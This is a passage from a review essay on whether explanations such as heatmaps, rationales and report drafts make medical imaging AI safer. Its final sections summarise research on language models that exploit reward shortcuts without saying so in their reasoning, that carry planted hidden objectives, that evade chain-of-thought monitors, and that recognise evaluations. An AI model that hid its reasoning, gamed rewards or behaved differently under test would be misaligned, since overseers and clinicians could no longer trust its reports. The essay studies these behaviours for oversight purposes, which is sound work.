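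If the manufacturer of the chest-tube device had used a prototype network, one of the prototypes might have been a picture of a tube. Barnett and colleagues' final network has only 11 prototypes, so a reviewer could look through all of them in minutes, without already suspecting a problem or finding a patient whose image revealed it. No other approach offers such a simple check. But the check fails if the displayed patch shows the edge of the lung while the matching features come from a tube elsewhere in the image.

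Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates it as requiring the deployer to prove that no such model exists, which would be very hard. The milder rule would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule seems more workable for imaging because it would produce the evidence still missing from the argument about accuracy.

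### Practical substitutes

Companies can also offer clinicians explanations other than heatmaps. In a 2026 framework in the American Journal of Roentgenology, Savage, Sulam and colleagues recommend matching the explanation to the task: boxes or outlines for searches and biopsies, measurements for decisions based on a threshold, and similar or altered images for judgements that depend on the whole image, such as bone age. These options work differently as safeguards, as the chest-tube device shows.

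| Substitute | What it could reveal about the chest-tube device |
|---|---|
| Trained detection marks | Whether the software can locate trapped air without a tube, if the test reports those patients separately |
| Confidence estimates | Probably little, since the software can be confident and wrong |
| Similar past cases | A suspicious pattern, if nearly all the retrieved cases have tubes |
| Counterfactual images | The tube disappearing when the prediction changes, if the generator can draw tubes |
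| Local testing | Low sensitivity in an emergency department |
| Monitoring | Missed cases, if the hospital records final diagnoses |

Detection marks have the best evidence, from both localization tests and reader studies. A radiologist can also check a mark against the tissue in the image, although a mark from a separate network doesn't explain the classifier's score.

In the three-site chest X-ray study, confidence estimates separated correct flags from incorrect ones better than heatmaps did, though still weakly. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* finds comparatively few studies of uncertainty, so there is little evidence of how such estimates affect clinicians.

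The evidence for similar past cases is weaker, and neither the survey of surgeons nor Prinster and colleagues' experiment showed a clear advantage for them.

Counterfactual images helped DeGrave and colleagues' investigation. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that showing physicians what would have changed the software's output may help them decide whether to agree with it. Rudin objects that the smallest change that flips an output can differ from person to person, and that knowing that change doesn't help a clinician add information the model never had. Babic and colleagues favour a related option, letting users request outputs for altered inputs. They cite evidence that this makes people more willing to accept an algorithm's predictions, but that is a benefit only if the predictions are good.

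Local testing can find a problem without explaining it. Mirai predicts a woman's future risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. Its C-index is roughly the probability that, of two women, the one who develops cancer sooner had the higher predicted risk. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* gives values of 0.76 to 0.81 for test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found only 0.63 in Mexican women, and 0.55 on one manufacturer's machines, though that last figure is uncertain (interval 0.4 to 0.7). A hospital serving these women would have overestimated Mirai's performance if it had relied on the earlier results.

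Even a small local test could reveal the chest-tube device's weakness. Based on the manufacturer's figures, a hospital would expect the device to flag about 16 of 20 emergency patients with a pneumothorax and no tube, but it would flag only about 10. Finding someone to do this testing is difficult, however. The American College of Radiology notes that US providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI, and that small practices may lack the resources to do either.

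Monitoring after installation faces the same problem, and RSNA warns that radiology AI can fail silently. The software gives no alert when it misses a pneumothorax. RSNA wants vendors and users to be able to report changes in performance to the FDA. The American College of Radiology proposed that, if the FDA granted the petition, manufacturers be required to join an independent national registry that compares results across sites and patient groups. Such a registry would reveal the chest-tube device's problem only if it recorded which patients had tubes or reported emergency departments separately.

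### Common ground

Supporters and critics of explanations agree that any explanation shown to clinicians needs its own validation. Lago and colleagues based their four criteria on this requirement, and Savage and colleagues put technical robustness before everything else. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* recommends explanations but says they should never replace prospective clinical validation. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, few prospective studies have examined whether explanations improve diagnosis or reduce errors.

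The disagreement is also narrower when developers use the explanations. Babic and colleagues accept that explanations may help researchers generate testable hypotheses, and Rudin acknowledges that a saliency map can show which parts of an image a classifier ignores. They object to treating an explanation as a reason to trust the product.

A regulator could base approval on performance but require the manufacturer to search for shortcuts by any method it chooses, list the cues it suspects, and report accuracy with and without each one. Neither side has much reason to oppose this rule. The chest-tube device would fail if its manufacturer listed the tube and reported accuracy without it. The rule would not catch a cue that nobody thought of, and the hospital would have to find it by counting missed diagnoses.

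## Do the findings carry over to more capable AI systems?

Newer radiology models write their findings and reasons in sentences instead of colouring part of the image. Like heatmaps, written reasons can be convincing without showing what drove the model's answer. But a radiologist can check the written claims against the image, and the model may use the text it writes to reach its answer.

### Software that drafts the report

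South Korea has approved at least two products that draft chest X-ray reports. Its regulator approved Soombit.ai's AIRead-CXR as a class 3 device on 1 April 2026, according to a news article about the company, *숨빗AI, 시리즈A·스케일업 팁스로 150억원 확보* (백, 2026). AIRead-CXR was trained on about 14 million images and reports, and takes one or two seconds to draft a report covering at least 57 findings. In June, Deepnoid announced a class 3 approval for M4CXR, which covers 41 findings (Kim, 2026).

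a2z Radiology AI (2026) announced in November that its a2z-Drafter was certified in the European Union to detect findings and draft reports on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. Constantin (2026) writes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that another company, Vara, has certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Because no radiologist would see a heatmap or written reason for those mammograms, neither can act as a safeguard.

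The United States is further behind. In June 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the FDA had authorised none of the report drafters then in development, although some practices were using them in research studies. Cognita and Aidoc had received breakthrough designations, which bring closer contact with the agency and faster review but no permission to sell. Harrison.ai received one in November for a drafting product that the FDA had still not cleared. According to the company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), 16 per cent of breakthrough devices have gained marketing authorisation.

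A draft report is harder to test than a detection mark because it can contain thousands of possible findings, each with a location, a severity and a comparison with earlier images. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing every finding would be infeasible. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, found them generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, so the change from heatmaps to written reports hasn't solved the location problem.

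Most of the evidence for these drafts concerns speed. With AIRead's drafts, five radiologists who read 758 chest X-rays saved an average of 14 seconds per image and became more sensitive to certain findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. Models that also write out their reasoning appear to save time. With *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), the average time to read and report a CT scan fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reports that the time for abnormal X-rays fell from about 5.5 to 2.5 minutes, and that radiologists clearly preferred the full reasoning to a bare list of labels.

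Both reasoning studies also asked radiologists whether the AI had biased them towards wrong conclusions. Readers are poor judges of this. In Prinster and colleagues' study, physicians agreed faster with boxed advice, whether it was right or wrong, but didn't rate it as more useful. The CT readers also said they had missed nothing in their own review, so that study could show little about whether the model's reasoning catches errors.

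Radiologists as a profession have been more cautious. *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, a blog post by jryoungw, describes a 2025 position statement by the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology, for which 20 specialists tried two drafting tools on 60 X-rays from their own hospitals. They reached a positive consensus only for health screening, on the tool's reliability and its use in hospitals where a radiologist checks every report. In *촤우식 딥노이드 "의료 AI 선도기업 될 것"* (조, 2026), a radiologist who helped shape M4CXR said that earlier products that only marked suspicious spots had slowed him down because he had to recheck each spot. He valued a draft that could clear normal images, but warned of invented findings, unclear liability and over-reliance.

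### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

In a study published in *Radiology* on 11 August 2026, a team at Seoul National University Hospital tested what happens when a written rationale supports a wrong diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* names Jiyoung Song as the team's leader, but RT Medical names Taehee Lee.

Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases from a Korean teaching collection, first alone and then with suggestions and rationales from a language model. In one arm, GPT-5 was given radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76 per cent of the time, while in the other, GPT-4o was given the images and was right 27 per cent of the time. Because both the model and the input differed between the arms, the gap doesn't show how much the descriptions helped.

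Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio multiplies those odds. Suppose readers accept 30 per cent of wrong suggestions. The odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43, and a better rationale raises them to

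$$0.43 \times 1.71 \approx 0.73, \qquad \text{a probability of } \frac{0.73}{1.73} \approx 42\%.$$

If readers also reject 30 per cent of correct suggestions, the ratio of 0.79 lowers that to about 25 per cent. With the better rationale, readers would accept about 5 more of every 100 correct suggestions and about 12 more of every 100 wrong ones. On these invented starting rates, the better rationale adds more correct acceptances than wrong ones only if the model is right more than about 72 per cent of the time. GPT-5 with expert descriptions would be just above that threshold, and GPT-4o would be far below it.

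In one published case, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma for a chest wall mass, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. The model's rationale had scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Readers with more expertise had lower odds of accepting wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). RT Medical quotes the team as concluding that explainability benefits "those able to critically appraise it".

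However, the team didn't assign good and bad rationales at random. A wrong diagnosis that resembles the right one is easier to argue for and easier to believe, so some of the effect may come from the diagnosis itself.

In the mammography experiment described by AuntMinnieEurope, by contrast, heatmaps made radiologists less likely to follow wrong advice, perhaps because the researchers had altered the advice by hand. In the Seoul study, the model that made the mistake also generated the rationales, which supported its wrong answer. A rationale written for the original answer might help readers spot an altered recommendation as well as a heatmap did, but neither study tested this.

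A randomised experiment had more favourable results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. One group had no AI. Each of the other three saw one type of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The group with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, and 7.2 points higher than the group given little or no explanation.

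| What radiologists saw | Wrong diagnoses they followed | Accuracy on cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 77.6% |
| Diagnosis only | 25.0–30.6% | 89.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 63.3–80.0% | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% | 94.0% |

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists being better able to judge the advice. The table only partly supports this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with no real explanation, and the list of five stands out as the harmful format. GPT-4 was also right on one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. On cases where its correctness was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, though a regression that adjusted for correctness across all cases still showed a benefit.

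Errors in the reasoning seem to have had little effect on whether radiologists followed a correct diagnosis. They followed 90.8 per cent of correct diagnoses when the reasoning was also correct and 94.0 per cent when it contained an error. The reader experiments with heatmaps did not include this comparison.

Citations may be more useful than reasoning because readers can look them up. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians used CORA, an assistant that cited sources. CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of questions where at least one citation supported its answer and on 65.8 per cent of the others. A supporting citation was therefore a sign that the answer was correct, which a plausible heatmap was not in the three-site X-ray test. But supporting citations also made physicians more likely to accept CORA's remaining errors. Physicians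 who were right at first switched to a wrong answer from CORA in about 35 per cent of cases overall, and in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the wrong answer.

### Does the stated reasoning mention what drove the answer?

The most direct way to test a heatmap's fidelity is to change something in the image, such as a chest tube, and check whether the score changes. Researchers can do the same with text. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

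They also trained models on tasks where an unintended shortcut earned the reward. The models learned to use the shortcut on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. This closely resembles a classifier that relies on a hospital's marker while its heatmap highlights the lung. Both models tested are from early 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

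*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) audited medical imaging agents and found a similar failure on images. The agents first assessed an image on their own and then received a false finding. When they adopted it, their written rationales almost never recorded the conflict with their earlier assessment. None did in ten of the eleven combinations of model and condition, and 2 of 13 did in the other. In every combination, at least two thirds of these rationales cited the image as the basis for the wrong answer.

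In one case, the strongest model had correctly described a normally domed diaphragm with no flattening. After the false claim, it described overexpanded lungs and a flattened diaphragm. At worst, a heatmap directs a reader to the wrong place, whereas this rationale included a sign that the same model had just ruled out. A radiologist with the image open could catch the mistake by checking the diaphragm, but a doctor who reads only the report could not.

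The audit was a pilot with few cases in each combination, and another language model classified the rationales. Still, both experiments support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Written reasoning easily passes the weight-scrambling test, because a language model with random weights produces gibberish and fluent text therefore depends on training. The test is more informative for tools that examine the network's internals.

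The best known of these is the sparse autoencoder. At each step, a layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, $a$. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild this list from a large dictionary of directions $d_j$, using only a few at a time:

$$a \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j, \qquad \text{with most } f_j = 0.$$

Here $b$ is a constant and $f_j$ is how strongly dictionary entry $j$ is active. Each entry is called a feature. Researchers or another language model give each feature a name, such as "legal language", based on the passages that activate it most. The feature counts as interpretable if its name lets someone predict which new passages will activate it.

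In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Automated interpretability scores were similar for both. A random network still passes on enough information about its input to support features that respond to one particular word, and such features are easy to name. Similarly, heatmaps that trace the bright structures on an X-ray fail because the pattern comes from the input rather than from anything the network learned.

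The features of the trained networks were more abstract, so the tool detects something the networks learned in training, but the usual score doesn't measure it. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include a random network for comparison, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for heatmaps.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In artificial data with known features, ordinary autoencoders recovered 9 per cent of the features while explaining 71 per cent of the variation. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random dictionaries or activations scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A convincing set of named features is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

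### Audits with planted faults

Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in image classifiers to see whether heatmaps would reveal them. Researchers now run similar tests on language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, partly by using sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

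*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an AI agent could investigate language models with different sets of tools. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that the model doesn't disclose when asked. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only prompt the model and don't examine its internals, especially those that use a second model to generate many varied prompts.

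Some tools also produced useful evidence when tested alone but didn't help the agent reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that developers should test an auditing tool together with the investigator who will use it. Similarly, a heatmap that locates disease fairly well may not improve a doctor's diagnosis. The comparison isn't exact, because the investigator in *AuditBench* was an AI agent. Human auditors might make better use of the same tools, or be more easily misled by them.

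### Where the comparison breaks

A heatmap is a by-product that doesn't affect the score, but when a language model reasons in writing, the text can affect its answer because the model reads its own earlier words as it produces the next ones. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that the model needs for a hard task from reasoning that merely justifies an answer it could have given anyway. They found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when they needed the written steps.

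The hints Chen and colleagues used required hardly any reasoning, so the low disclosure rates they found may not apply to long, difficult tasks. It is unclear which case is closer to radiology. Recognising a large pneumothorax probably doesn't require written reasoning, but combining a scan with a complicated medical history might. The drafting studies measured time and radiologists' opinions, and didn't test whether the models needed the reasoning they displayed.

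Researchers can also change features inside a model, which is a stronger test than only looking at them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a model that correctly answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with those for California, the answer became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step about the state. The method resembles swapping the markers on COVID-19 X-rays, except that it changes the network's internal features instead of the image.

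Editing a model's behaviour with an autoencoder isn't a conclusive test of the autoencoder either. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, partly random autoencoders worked about as well for this as trained ones, scoring 0.73 against 0.72 for the trained ones. A successful edit therefore shows that a direction affects the output, but not that the autoencoder has correctly identified the concepts the model uses.

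The last difference weakens the case for relying on performance tests. An image classifier gives the same X-ray the same score in a reader study and in a clinic, but a capable language model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Auditors can therefore no longer assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, although recognising a test doesn't prove that it will behave differently.

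Babic and colleagues' comparison with drug trials depends on the product behaving in use as it did in the trial. That may not hold for a model that can recognise a trial, so evidence from inside the network might be worth more for such a model than for an X-ray classifier, even if the tools for obtaining it are still unreliable. This is an inference from separate lines of research, and none of these studies tested whether a report-drafting model recognises an evaluation, or whether looking at its internal features would reveal a fault that a clinical trial had missed.
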